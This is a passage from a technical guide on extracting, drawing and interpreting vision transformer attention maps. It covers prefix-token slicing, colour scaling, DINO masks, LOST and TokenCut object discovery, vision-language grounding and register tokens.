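| `rope`, `cos` and `sin`, `rotate_half` | Rotary embeddings | Capture vectors after the rotation, or reuse the layer's angles and pairing |
| `num_prefix_tokens`, `num_register_tokens` | Tokens that stand for no patch | Read the count from the model |
| `F.linear(x, weight=self.qkv.weight, ...)` | The `qkv` module never runs | Hook another point in the layer |
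| `relative_position_bias_table`, `attention_biases` | Position bias | Add it before the softmax |
| `F.normalize` with `logit_scale` | Cosine attention | Use the learned scale in place of 1/√d |
| `attn_mask` | Padding or window borders | Apply it with the layer's own convention |
| `window_partition`, `torch.roll` | Shifted windows | Map each window back to its token numbers |
| `sr_ratio`, separate `q` and `kv` layers | Possibly fewer keys than queries | Check the matrix shape and use the key grid for columns |
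| `attn_pool`, `global_pool` | Output may not come from CLS | Use the pooling weights, or the patch rows if the model averages patches |
| Two softmaxes and a `lambda` | Differential attention | Subtract, and keep negative weights |
| Keys multiplied by values first, no softmax | Linear attention | Do not apply a softmax; calculate implied weights if needed |
| Queries and keys transposed before their product | Channel attention | Do not draw a patch map |

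## Turning an attention matrix into a picture

An attention map of ViT-B/16 shows only one row of attention weights, so making the map requires choosing a query row, a layer and a way to combine heads. The code then removes the weights for tokens that don't correspond to image patches, reshapes the rest to the patch grid, enlarges the grid and assigns colours. These choices can change which patch looks brightest and how sharply it stands out, even with the same correct matrix.

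### The query row

Most maps show the CLS row, but a patch's row can also be drawn as a map. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, includes such maps for several reference points per image. These maps can show how the model groups parts of an image, but because they come from the last layer, they do not explain an output computed from CLS.

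Some models have no CLS token. For Swin and PVT, Baxevanakis and colleagues averaged the matrix over all queries and heads, which gives the attention that each token receives on average. This average has a direct meaning in the last layer of a model that averages its patch tokens to get its output. For one head with N queries, the mean of the outputs is

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij v_j = Σ_j ā_j v_j, with ā_j = (1/N) Σ_i A_ij

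so the column means ā_j weight the values just as a CLS row would. (Swin's windows first have to go back onto the full grid, and a model with an attention-pooling head already has a suitable row.)

Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so averaging over the wrong axis gives 1/N everywhere. The picture should then be a single colour, but plotting software that stretches the colours to fit the data will turn rounding errors into a speckled pattern.

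### The layer

The last layer is the usual choice because its CLS row feeds the output directly, but models differ in how much that layer changes the CLS state. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared the CLS state after each layer of DINOv2 with the final state. In the small, base and large models, the state changed sharply in the last layer. In the 1.1-billion-parameter "giant" model, it was already very close to its final form one layer earlier. A last-layer map of the giant model therefore shows only where a small final change to the CLS state came from.

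### One head, the mean or the maximum

Heads in the same layer can attend to different things. When Caron and colleagues gave each last-layer head of a small DINO model its own colour, the colours fell on different objects or parts of objects. Averaging the heads merges these regions and treats all heads as equally important, which *GMAR* (2025) warns can mislead.

The order of operations matters too. In this invented example, one head puts most of its attention on CLS and the other puts most on three patches.

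| | CLS | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the weights | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.155 | 0.255 |
| Each head rescaled to sum to 1 over patches, then averaged | – | 0.456 | 0.217 | 0.328 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Patch 3 is brightest in the plain mean, but patch 1 is brightest if the code rescales each head first. Rescaling gives head A as much influence as head B, although head A puts only a tenth of its attention on patches. The maximum reproduces head B and hides head A. It also no longer sums to 1 and tends to brighten the background as the number of heads grows, because a single head attending to a patch is enough to make it bright. The plain mean is the safest default, with the separate heads shown beside it where space allows.

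A figure may also show a single head because it looks best. Caron and colleagues showed "the best head" when they compared DINO with a supervised model. The script *evaluate_segmentation.py* similarly compares every head's mask with the true outline of each object and keeps the highest score. Because this choice depends on the true outline, the score is higher than a user could expect from a head fixed beforehand. It also favors a model with twelve heads over one with six, because there are twice as many masks to choose from.

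### Removing prefix tokens

CLS, distillation and register tokens are called prefix tokens because they usually come before the patch tokens. A row of the attention matrix can be reshaped into a grid only after their columns are removed. The distillation token is a second output token, which DeiT's distilled models train to match another network's predictions. In evaluation mode, timm averages the class scores from the CLS and distillation tokens, so both tokens' rows are worth drawing.

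| | Plain ViT-B/16 | Distilled DeiT | DINOv2 with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 197 | 198 | 261 |
| CLS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other prefix tokens | none | 1 (distillation) | 1 to 4 (registers) |
| CLS-to-patch slice | `[0, 1:]` | `[0, 2:]` | `[0, 5:]` |
| Grid | 14×14 | 14×14 | 16×16 |
| Index of the patch in row 7, column 7 | 106 | 107 | 124 |

The index in the last line is prefix + row × grid width + column, with rows and columns counted from 0. For DINOv2, that is 5 + 7 × 16 + 7 = 124.

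The number of patches depends on the input size as well as the model. In the forum thread *How to get register token output values ?*, a user expected 261 tokens from a DINOv2 model in timm and got 1,374. A maintainer explained that the model's default input is 518 pixels wide, so it produces a 37×37 grid of patches plus five prefix tokens.

Many slicing mistakes cause an immediate error. Using `1:` on the distilled model leaves 197 values, which cannot fill a 14×14 grid. A slice that starts in the wrong place but keeps the right number of values is dangerous because it raises no error. For example, a 3×3 grid might have an object along its right edge, with a CLS row that contains 0.40 for CLS itself, followed by the values for the nine patches.

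| Correct slice, `1:10` | | | | Wrong slice, `0:9` | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.16** | | **0.40** | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.16** | | **0.16** | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.16** | | **0.16** | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the CLS token's attention to itself is left in the map, it fills the top-left cell, usually as the brightest value, and moves every patch one cell to the right. The right-hand column wraps round to the left edge, one row down, and the last patch is missing. On a 14×14 grid, an object in the middle moves by only one patch, which is easy to miss. It is easier to notice that the top-left corner is bright in every image.

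With registers, the shift can be larger. Some code removes only CLS, sets the grid's side length to the square root of the number of remaining values, rounded down, and discards the values that don't fit. For the 261-token model, 260 values remain, so the grid is 16 by 16 and the code keeps the first 256. The four registers fill the first four cells of the top row, and every patch moves four cells to the right. Because registers can receive a lot of attention, the result may look like a fault in the model.

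You can quickly test the slicing and reshaping by applying them to the token indices. `torch.arange(261)[5:].reshape(16, 16)` should have 5 in the top-left corner and 260 in the bottom-right.

Rectangular images can cause another mistake, because the reshape must take the grid's height before its width. In Facebook's *visualize attention*, the script behind DINO's maps, the variable `w_featmap` holds the number of rows and `h_featmap` the number of columns. The script uses them consistently, so its output is correct. But someone who copies the reshape into code that names height and width the usual way will turn a grid of 30 rows and 40 columns into one of 40 rows and 30 columns. The code will run without an error, but objects in the map will break up into diagonal streaks.

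### Enlarging the grid

A 14×14 map must be enlarged by a factor of 16 on each side to cover a 224-pixel image. Facebook's script copies each value into a square block, so the patches stay visible. eqxvision's *ViT*, a tutorial based on the same code, uses cubic interpolation, which produces smooth blobs instead of blocks. Each patch has only one weight per head, so any contour inside a patch comes from the interpolation, even when it appears to follow an ear or a wing.

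Cubic interpolation can also produce negative values, which softmax never does. Halfway between two cells, a common version weights the four nearest cells in the row by −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If the cells are 0.040, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the point halfway between the second and third gets about −0.0014.

More real detail requires more patches. Caron and colleagues used 480-pixel images and 8×8-pixel patches, which gave 3,601 tokens and maps with 18 times as many cells as those of ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels. Their figures therefore look sharper than a typical ViT-B/16 map partly because the grid is finer. Enlarging the input can also change the prediction, so the class scores need checking at the new size.

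### Back onto the photograph

The grid covers the image that entered the model, which may be only part of the original. A common procedure, and torchvision's default for ViT-B/16, resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224. For a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high, that crop corresponds to a 420×420 square in the original, which starts about 110 pixels from the left and 30 from the top and covers 57% of the picture.

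Stretching the map over the whole photograph would put the left edge of the crop 110 pixels too far left and the right edge 110 pixels too far right. Patches near the centre would land almost where they should, so a test image with a centred object would not reveal the mistake.

The example in Hugging Face's *DINOv3* documentation instead squeezes a whole photograph of the same size to 224×224 without cropping, so stretching the map back to the original size is correct, and each patch covers about 46×34 pixels of the original. Facebook's script resizes to 480×480 by default, then trims the right and bottom edges to a multiple of the patch size. This removes nothing with 8- or 16-pixel patches and 4 pixels from each of those edges with 14-pixel patches.

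The simplest solution is to draw the map over the preprocessed image, after undoing the colour normalisation. If the figure needs the original photograph, the code should place the map over the region kept by the crop and leave the rest uncovered.

### The colour scale

By default, Matplotlib maps the lowest value in a picture to the first colour of the scale and the highest to the last. Facebook's script sets no fixed limits when it saves each head, so it uses this default. The invented rows below, which each cover four patches, give identical pictures.

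| | Prefix tokens | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A, weights | 0.916 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| Row A, colour position | – | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Row B, weights | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| Row B, colour position | – | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

Row A puts less than a tenth of its attention on the image. Row B puts nearly all of it there but spreads it almost evenly, and the colour scale stretches a difference of 0.03 over its full range. Two numbers tell the rows apart. One is the total on patches, S, which is 0.084 for row A and 0.960 for row B. The other is the entropy of the patch weights after dividing them by S:

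H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j, with p_j = a_j / S

Entropy is 0 when one patch has all the patch attention and log₂ N when N patches share it equally. Here it is 0.99 bits for row A and 1.998 for row B, out of a possible 2. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of patches, about 2.0 for row A and 4.0 for row B. The maximum entropy is 7.6 bits for a 14×14 grid and 8 for a 16×16 grid.

```python
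def patch_map(attention, prefix, height, width, query=0):
    # attention: (heads, tokens, tokens), one image and one layer
    row = attention.float().mean(dim=0)[query, prefix:]
    assert row.numel() == height * width
    total = row.sum()
    p = row / total
    entropy = -(p * p.clamp_min(1e-12).log2()).sum()
    return row.reshape(height, width), total.item(), entropy.item()
```

In real models, the total attention on patches varies widely. Lappe and Giese measured how the last-layer CLS token of DINOv2 models with registers divided its attention between patches and registers. The small and base models put more attention on patches, while the large and giant models put more on registers. In the giant model, patches received most of the attention for some images and almost none for others. For one image with a clean-looking map, the patches' contribution to the attention output had a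 cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were nearly orthogonal. Lappe and Giese note that the gap is not this large for every image.

Patch rows can also lose a large share of their attention when a map shows only patch columns. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) followed a group of background patches through DINOv2 ViT-L/14. The group's attention to CLS, which such a map would omit, reached 0.40 at layer 15.

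Rescaling an attention map can affect how it is described. *Rethinking the Self-Attention in Vision Transformers* scales the average map of each of DeiT-Base's 144 heads to run from 0 to 1, then describes most of the elements as zero. But softmax weights are positive, and some elements that are near zero after scaling may have large weights in a head whose largest weight is very large.

To compare pictures, it is better to start the scale at zero and use the same upper limit for all of them. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, recommend a common limit for explanation heat maps of grain images, because separate scaling gives every map's maximum the same shade. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) found that scaling maps of visual concepts separately for each image greatly increased the activation on images without the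 concept. Neither experiment used attention maps, but the scaling arithmetic is the same for them.

When maps share a colour limit, a few extremely bright patches can make the rest look black. If one patch has a weight of 0.30 and the other 195 share 0.69, those 195 average about 1% of the maximum and look black. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe this effect in maps with artifacts. Tětková and colleagues set the limit at the 99th percentile of the whole set of maps and give everything above it the top colour of the scale. On a single 14×14 map, the 99th percentile clips only about two patches, so it would not help with ten bright ones. A logarithmic scale is another option, but it makes small weights look much larger, so the caption has to mention it.

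Raw weights are also hard to compare between grids, since the average weight is much smaller with 3,601 tokens than with 197. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens corrects for this, so a value of 1 means an equal share of attention and 5 means five times that.

Rainbow colour scales change brightness unevenly, so some small differences in value look like edges. Matplotlib's default, viridis, avoids this by getting steadily lighter. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) acknowledges the controversy over rainbow scales but keeps one for its saliency maps because it is the norm. Overlaying a map on the photograph also distorts its colours, so at the 40% opacity in eqxvision's tutorial, the same weight looks different over snow and over asphalt. Showing the plain map beside the photograph, with a colour bar, lets readers estimate the weights.

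### Masks that keep a share of the attention

DINO's masks replace the colour scale with a yes-or-no decision for each patch. For each head, Facebook's script divides the patch weights by their total, sorts them from smallest to largest and adds them up in that order. To keep 60% of the attention, it discards patches as long as the running sum is no more than 40%, which leaves the smallest set of patches that holds at least 60%.

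In row A above, the mask keeps only patch 4, which has 73% of the patch attention. In row B, it keeps three of the four patches and drops either patch 1 or patch 2, although their weights are equal. The mask shows that row B is more spread out, which the colour picture did not. It still hides the 92% of row A's attention that went to prefix tokens, because the script divides by the patch total first. A 60% mask that covers nearly 60% of the image indicates almost uniform attention, and its outline then depends on tiny differences.

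Even a well-known paper can report the threshold inconsistently. Caron and colleagues give it as 60% in the main text and 80% in an appendix, but the scores for the random, supervised and DINO versions of ViT-S/16 are the same in both places. Readers who want to reproduce the masks can't tell from the paper which threshold produced those scores.

### Settings to report with a figure

The entries below are for an invented figure. For a single head, the third column also needs the rule that selected it.

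| Step | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Model | Exact checkpoint and library version |
| Input | Choice of images | First eight in the validation set |
| Input | Resizing and cropping | Shorter side to 256, central 224×224 |
| Selection | Layer | Last of 12 (index 11, counting from 0) |
| Selection | Query | CLS |
| Selection | Heads | Mean of all 12, with no rescaling before averaging |
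| Selection | Columns removed | CLS |
| Measurement | Total on patches | 0.84 |
| Measurement | Entropy over patches | 6.1 of 7.6 bits |
| Drawing | Enlargement | Nearest neighbour, from 14×14 |
| Drawing | Colours | Viridis, linear from 0 to 0.02, same limits in every panel |
| Drawing | Mask, if any | Smallest set with at least 60% of patch attention |

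## What attention maps are used for

Some uses of attention maps produce results that a benchmark can score, such as a box around an object or a more accurate answer about a photograph. Researchers can evaluate these uses without knowing whether a map explains a prediction.

### Object masks from DINO's attention

DINO trains a vision transformer without labels by making one network match another's output on different crops of the same image. Caron and colleagues turned its last-layer CLS attention into the 60% masks described in the previous section. They compared these masks with the true object outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012 (VOC12), a standard set of labelled photographs. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the mask and the object share divided by the total area they cover together. If a mask covers 60 patches, the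 object covers 50 and they share 40, the IoU is 40/70, or 57%.

| Training (IoU of the best head, in %) | 16-pixel patches (ViT-S/16) | 8-pixel patches (ViT-S/8) |
|---|---|---|
| None, random weights | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| With labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO, without labels | 45.9 | 44.7 |

Supervised training raised the score of an untrained ViT-S/16 by about 5 points, while DINO raised it by 24. Smaller patches produced sharper attention maps but did not improve overlap.

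These 2021 figures apply only to the last layer. *Teaching Matters* (2022) applied the same 60% rule to every layer, on a different set of images. Maps from the late layers of supervised models and CLIP matched objects much worse than those of self-supervised models, but maps from their early and middle layers came closer. Other self-supervised methods (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) produced maps about as good as DINO's. In CLIP's last layer, averaging the patch tokens' rows gave a much better mask than the CLS row. A poor CLS map from the last layer is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot separate objects from background.

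DINO has no class scores, so its masks cannot explain a choice of class. A high overlap with the labelled objects shows only that at least one head's CLS attention falls mostly on them.

### LOST and TokenCut use keys

Later methods found objects more reliably by using key vectors instead of attention weights. *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduced LOST, which works on one image at a time. It takes the keys of all patches from DINO's last layer and concatenates them across heads, which in ViT-S/16 gives each patch a vector of 6 × 64 = 384 numbers.

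1. It links two patches if the dot product of their keys is at least zero, and counts the links of each patch.
2. It picks the patch with the fewest links as the seed.
3. It looks at the 100 patches with the fewest links and adds those linked to the seed as further seeds.
4. It keeps every patch whose dot products with all the seeds sum to at least zero. The result is a box around the connected region that contains the first seed.

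LOST assumes that object patches resemble one another but not the background, and that the object is smaller than the background. Suppose an object covers 30 of 196 patches and both assumptions hold perfectly. Each object patch has 30 links and each background patch has 166, so the seed, which is the patch with the fewest links, falls on the object. If the object covers 120 patches, each background patch has only 76 links, and the seed falls on the background. The LOST paper acknowledges this failure and adds that the method cannot separate overlapping objects of the same class.

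The usual score for such methods is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with any labelled box. On VOC07, the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, LOST scored 61.9. Boxes drawn from CLS attention scored 45.8 with the best of the six heads and 21.6 with the worst. Choosing the best head required labels, but taking the box that overlapped most with the other five required none and scored 46.1.

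The comparison may be slightly unfair to attention. The baseline kept the 60% of patches with the highest weights, while DINO's masks keep only the top patches that together hold 60% of the total attention. When attention is concentrated in a few patches, the baseline's boxes will be larger than boxes drawn from DINO's masks.

Siméoni and colleagues also tried other tensors in LOST. Values scored 50.5 and queries 30.8. Replacing the key similarities throughout with query-key products, from which attention weights are computed, also gave 30.8, half the score of keys.

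Key similarities also contain information that the attention matrix does not. Adding the same vector to every key of a plain ViT, as a key bias does, leaves the attention weights unchanged. But this can change the sign of the dot product between two keys, which determines whether LOST links their patches. Two models with identical attention matrices could therefore produce different LOST boxes, so a good box is not evidence of where the model attended.

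Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, kept the keys but replaced the seed with a division of the whole image. Their method, TokenCut, gives a link a weight of 1 if the cosine between two keys is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise. It then looks for two groups of patches, A and B, that minimise

Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B)/C(A, V) + C(A, B)/C(B, V)

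where C(A, B) is the total weight of the links between the groups, and C(A, V) is the total weight of the links from A to all patches. The denominators discourage a cut that merely separates one or two patches from the rest.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so TokenCut solves (D − E)y = λDy, where E holds the link weights between patches and D holds each patch's total. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue assigns one number to each patch, and TokenCut splits the patches at the mean of these numbers. It treats the group containing the largest absolute value as the foreground and draws the box around that group's main connected region.

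Wang and colleagues describe TokenCut's eigenvector as an attention map, but its calculation uses no attention weights. TokenCut scored 68.8 on VOC07, 7 points above LOST. It still merges touching objects, misses parts of partly hidden objects, and sometimes finds a larger object than the labelled one.

MaskDistill combines the two kinds of evidence. It chooses its seeds by CLS attention and then grows the object region much as LOST does, according to *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (2023).

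### Object discovery in 2025 and 2026

For the DINOv3 paper, Siméoni and colleagues ran TokenCut on a range of recent models. They used the final patch states, because keys did not work consistently outside DINO, and tuned the similarity threshold. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, went back to last-layer keys and then tried selecting heads. The table gives CorLoc scores for these and the earlier experiments. COCO20k is a set of 19,817 more varied photographs.

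| Method | Tensor used | Model | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS attention, best head | Attention weights | DINO ViT-S/16 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | Last-layer keys | DINO ViT-S/16 | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | Last-layer keys | DINO ViT-S/16 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| TokenCut | Final patch states | DINO ViT-S/16 | 61.1 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| TokenCut | Final patch states | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 45.4 |
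| TokenCut | Final patch states | SigLIP 2 ViT-g/16 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 18.6 |
| TokenCut | Final patch states | DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 66.1 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| TokenCut | Last-layer keys | DINOv3 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| TokenCut, selected heads | Query, key and value similarities | DINOv3 | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The original DINO, a 2021 model with 21 million parameters, still scores highest when its keys are used. DINOv3 leads when all models are compared using their final patch states. DINOv2 scores lower than the original DINO, partly because of artifacts. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) raised DINOv2's LOST score by about 21 points by adding a register token at test time.

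DINOv3's CorLoc score on VOC07 is 66.1 with one tensor and 26.0 with another. The two experiments may also differ in model size and tuning, so the use of keys may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a CorLoc score is hard to interpret unless the paper names both the model and the tensor.

Rawlekar and colleagues measured the similarity between patches within every head, using queries, keys and values separately. They sorted the heads into five clusters and kept the cluster with the most last-layer heads. Over 4,000 images, 4 of the 12 last-layer heads rarely belonged to this cluster, while many heads a few layers earlier did. Removing the last-layer heads outside the cluster raised the VOC07 score from 26.0 to 27.5, and adding heads in the cluster from all layers raised it to 30.8. Useful information about objects is therefore spread over several layers.

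A model can classify images well even if its features work poorly with TokenCut. In the DINOv3 comparison, a linear classifier on SigLIP 2 features reached 89.1% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above DINOv3's 88.4%, but TokenCut found the object in only 20.5% of VOC07 images when it used SigLIP 2 features.

Researchers now also use object discovery to test new training methods. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) used LOST to compare encoders in image-generating transformers, and its redesigned encoder raised the VOC12 score from 42.5 to 58.4. *VINO* (2026) trained small ViTs on walking-tour videos and scored 34.8 on VOC12, against 24.8 for DINO trained on similar footage. *VINO* takes a high CorLoc as a sign that the model's internal attention aligns with objects, which would follow only if the boxes came from attention weights.

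### How far a head reaches

Attention weights are the right evidence for questions about the heads themselves. A common measure is mean attention distance, the average distance in pixels between a patch and the patches it attends to. For one head and N patches, it is

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij δ_ij

where δ_ij is the distance between the centres of patches i and j. The example below uses a 3×3 grid of 16-pixel patches and a query in the centre.

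| Key token | Number | Weight of each | Distance in pixels | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 1 | 0.20 | – | – |
| The query's own patch | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Patches sharing a side | 4 | 0.08 | 16 | 5.12 |
| Diagonal patches | 4 | 0.02 | 22.6 | 1.81 |

The attention-weighted sum of distances is 6.93 pixels. The CLS token has no position, so the sum excludes its 20% of the attention, and the remaining weights add up to 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives 8.66 pixels, the average distance for the attention on image patches. The code by Roy Gosthipaty and Paul omits this division, so a head that puts 90% of its attention on CLS will look local regardless of where the other 10% goes.

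The mean attention distance also depends on the query's position. When attention is spread evenly over the nine patches, the distance is 17.2 pixels for a query in the centre patch and 26.2 for one in a corner, which is why the measure averages over all queries. On the 14×14 grid of ViT-B/16, a head with even attention would average just under 120 pixels.

Roy Gosthipaty and Paul computed the distances for several ViTs over 1,000 ImageNet images. Within a model, some heads attended nearby and others across the image, but attention became more global in deeper layers. Pretraining on a larger dataset also made it more global. Distillation from a convolutional network, which works with small neighbourhoods, made it more local. Part of that last effect could come from the code, because a distilled model has a second prefix token and the code also counts any attention to it as zero distance.

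Mean attention distance measures how far across the image a head attends, but not what the head responds to. In a deep layer, even a head that attends mostly to nearby patches can pass on information from the whole image.

### Training heads to specialise

Different heads can also attend to different parts of the image. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) averaged each last-layer head's CLS attention map over the ImageNet validation set. In a ViT-L/16 trained with the DINOv2 method and registers, most heads concentrated on the centre of the image, where photographers usually put the subject.

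They then added two label-free training losses that encourage heads to cover different regions. For each image, the training code picks a random box and finds the last-layer heads with the most attention inside it. For the first loss, it switches off the other heads and trains the model to match a teacher network's output for the cropped box. For the second, the teacher receives the image with the box masked out, and the model uses only the heads that attend outside the box.

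| Measure | DINOv2 losses only | Second loss added | Both losses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS attention masks, IoU on ImageNet-Segmentation | 63.7 | 63.7 | 67.3 |
| LOST, CorLoc on VOC07 | 58.6 | 42.0 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet accuracy, nearest neighbours | 81.7 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier | 82.6 | 81.7 | 81.8 |

With both losses, the heads spread out over the image and the model located objects better, but it classified slightly worse. The second loss alone left the attention masks as good as before but cut the LOST score by nearly 17 points. LOST could use keys, queries or values from any of the last four layers, so the drop does not come from a poor choice of tensor. A training change can therefore seem harmless when judged by attention weights but harmful when judged by the keys, queries and values.

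Nozawa and colleagues also tested whether they could use the maps to control the model's output. They searched for images containing a particular object, and for each query they kept only the heads that attended to that object. On COCO, this raised the share of relevant images among the top 100 from 52.7% to 55.9% for the new model, and from 54.2% to 55.2% for the original. The gains are small, but selecting heads by their maps did move the output towards the chosen object, so the maps carried some information about what each head contributed.

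### Two kinds of attention in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, the image encoder's patches attend to one another before the model uses the question, so the encoder's attention map is the same for "What colour is the cup?" and "Who is at the door?" In the language model, the question's tokens attend to image tokens, so the map can change with the question. Captions should name the component a map comes from, because the two kinds of map look alike.

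**Grounding** means linking words to the part of the image they refer to. A simple method is to average the question tokens' attention to each image token and pick the image token with the highest average. Zhang and colleagues tested this on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details, with a box around each queried object. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, the most-attended image token almost never fell inside the box, because attention sinks had the highest averages.

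Each sink's key pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text token that received the most attention. Setting each sink key's component along that direction to the median for the image keys removed the sink. The top image token then fell inside the box for 47% of images in Qwen3-VL-8B and 72% in InternVL3.5-8B, but only 16% in Pixtral-12B. The three models' accuracy changed by at most three points. The raw map had pointed to the wrong place even when the model answered correctly.

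An encoder's map can also help a vision-language model ground its answers in the image. Rawlekar and colleagues made an object map with a separate self-supervised ViT. They ran the vision-language model once on the photograph and once on the map, with a request to describe the highlighted regions, then combined the next-word scores from the two runs. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 83.6%. The model invented fewer objects, which raised precision from 73.3% to 87.4%, but it also missed more real ones. The published F1 scores imply that recall fell from about 86% to 78%. Because the map came from another network, the improvement isn't evidence about LLaVA's own attention.

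**Cropping** gives the model a closer view of the region its attention map highlights. Zhang and colleagues start with the cleaned map and wait until the model is uncertain about its next word, measured by the entropy of its predictions. They then cut out the window with the most attention, a third of the image's width and height, and insert it into the model's reasoning as a second image. The method needs no training, and across ten models and four benchmarks it improved 39 of 40 results, by 4.3 points on average.

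The gain shows that the map can find a region worth enlarging, but not that attention to that region produced the original answer, because the crop supplies detail the model did not have before. In another experiment in the same paper, redirecting the attention freed from the sinks to the image raised attention to the queried object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not change.

**Token pruning** saves computation by removing the image tokens that receive the least attention. Dropping half of 1,000 image tokens after an early layer cuts the number of attention weights between image tokens to a quarter in every later layer. Pruning by encoder attention can happen before the language model runs, but it keeps the same tokens for every question. The choice of tokens can adapt to the question if it is based on the language model's attention, but the model must first process all the tokens for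 a few layers.

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues show how a pruning rule can go wrong. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where sinks were strongest, about four sinks per image held 66% of the attention paid to the image. A rule that keeps the 500 most-attended tokens wastes about four places on them. A rule that keeps the smallest set holding 60% of the attention could keep only sinks and discard the queried object. Yet stopping the sinks from drawing attention left 99% of that model's answers unchanged, so its most-attended image tokens were among the least useful. This does not hold for Gemma-4, whose sinks contribute heavily to the output of their layers.

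If accuracy holds up after pruning, the later layers did not need the dropped tokens, though the early layers may have used them and copied their information into the tokens that were kept. A fair test also compares attention-based pruning with keeping the same number of random or evenly spaced tokens, since neighbouring patches often contain similar information and almost any selection may work.

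## Bright patches that do not mark the object

Attention maps from many vision transformers show a few very bright patches on empty sky, a blank wall or a blurred background. Careful extraction does not remove them, because the model does put that much weight there. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the bright patches in DINOv2 to a small group of unusual patch tokens. Later studies found that this explanation fits some models better than others.

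### High-norm tokens in DINOv2

DINOv2 beat DINO on most benchmarks but did badly with LOST, an object-discovery method that compares patches. To find out why, Darcet and colleagues measured the length, or norm, of every patch token at the output of DINOv2's largest model. Most norms lay between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of the tokens had norms above 150, which is about six patches per image on a 16×16 grid. DINO had no such group of high-norm tokens. The researchers chose the cutoff of 150 by eye from the two humps in the distribution, and other models need other cutoffs.

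These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They occurred on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours at the start of the network, so the model could discard the content of one such patch and lose little information about the image.

To find out what the tokens contained, the team trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single patch token.

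| Prediction from one patch token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Its position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Its position, average distance from the truth | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Its pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft type, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% |

Probes recover less about a patch from a high-norm token than from an ordinary one, but they classify the whole image more accurately. The gain in accuracy is only 3 points on ImageNet but over 60 on aircraft and cars. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. The probe results show that high-norm tokens contain this information, but not that later layers use it.

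High-norm tokens were also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs usually have background. In the original DINOv2 they also formed vertical stripes, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. Darcet and colleagues linked the stripes to the training code, which shrank the 16×16 grid of position vectors to 7×7 without smoothing it first. Adding the smoothing removed the stripes but not the high-norm tokens.

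### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues added extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input to give the models somewhere to keep global information. They trained the models from scratch and discarded the registers at the output. The high norms then appeared on the registers instead of the patches. In a test on aircraft types, a register gave 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from a high-norm patch in the same model trained without registers.

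One register was enough to remove the visible spots. The team chose four, which added less than 2% to the computation. In a DINOv2 ViT-L, the four registers raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8% and the score on ADE20k, a benchmark for labelling every pixel, from 46.6 to 47.9.

The effect on LOST was much larger for two of the three models. With registers, DINOv2's score on VOC07 rose from 35.3 to 55.4, still below the original DINO's 61.9. The score of DeiT-III, a supervised model, rose from 11.7 to 27.1. The score of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, although registers removed its high-norm tokens as well.

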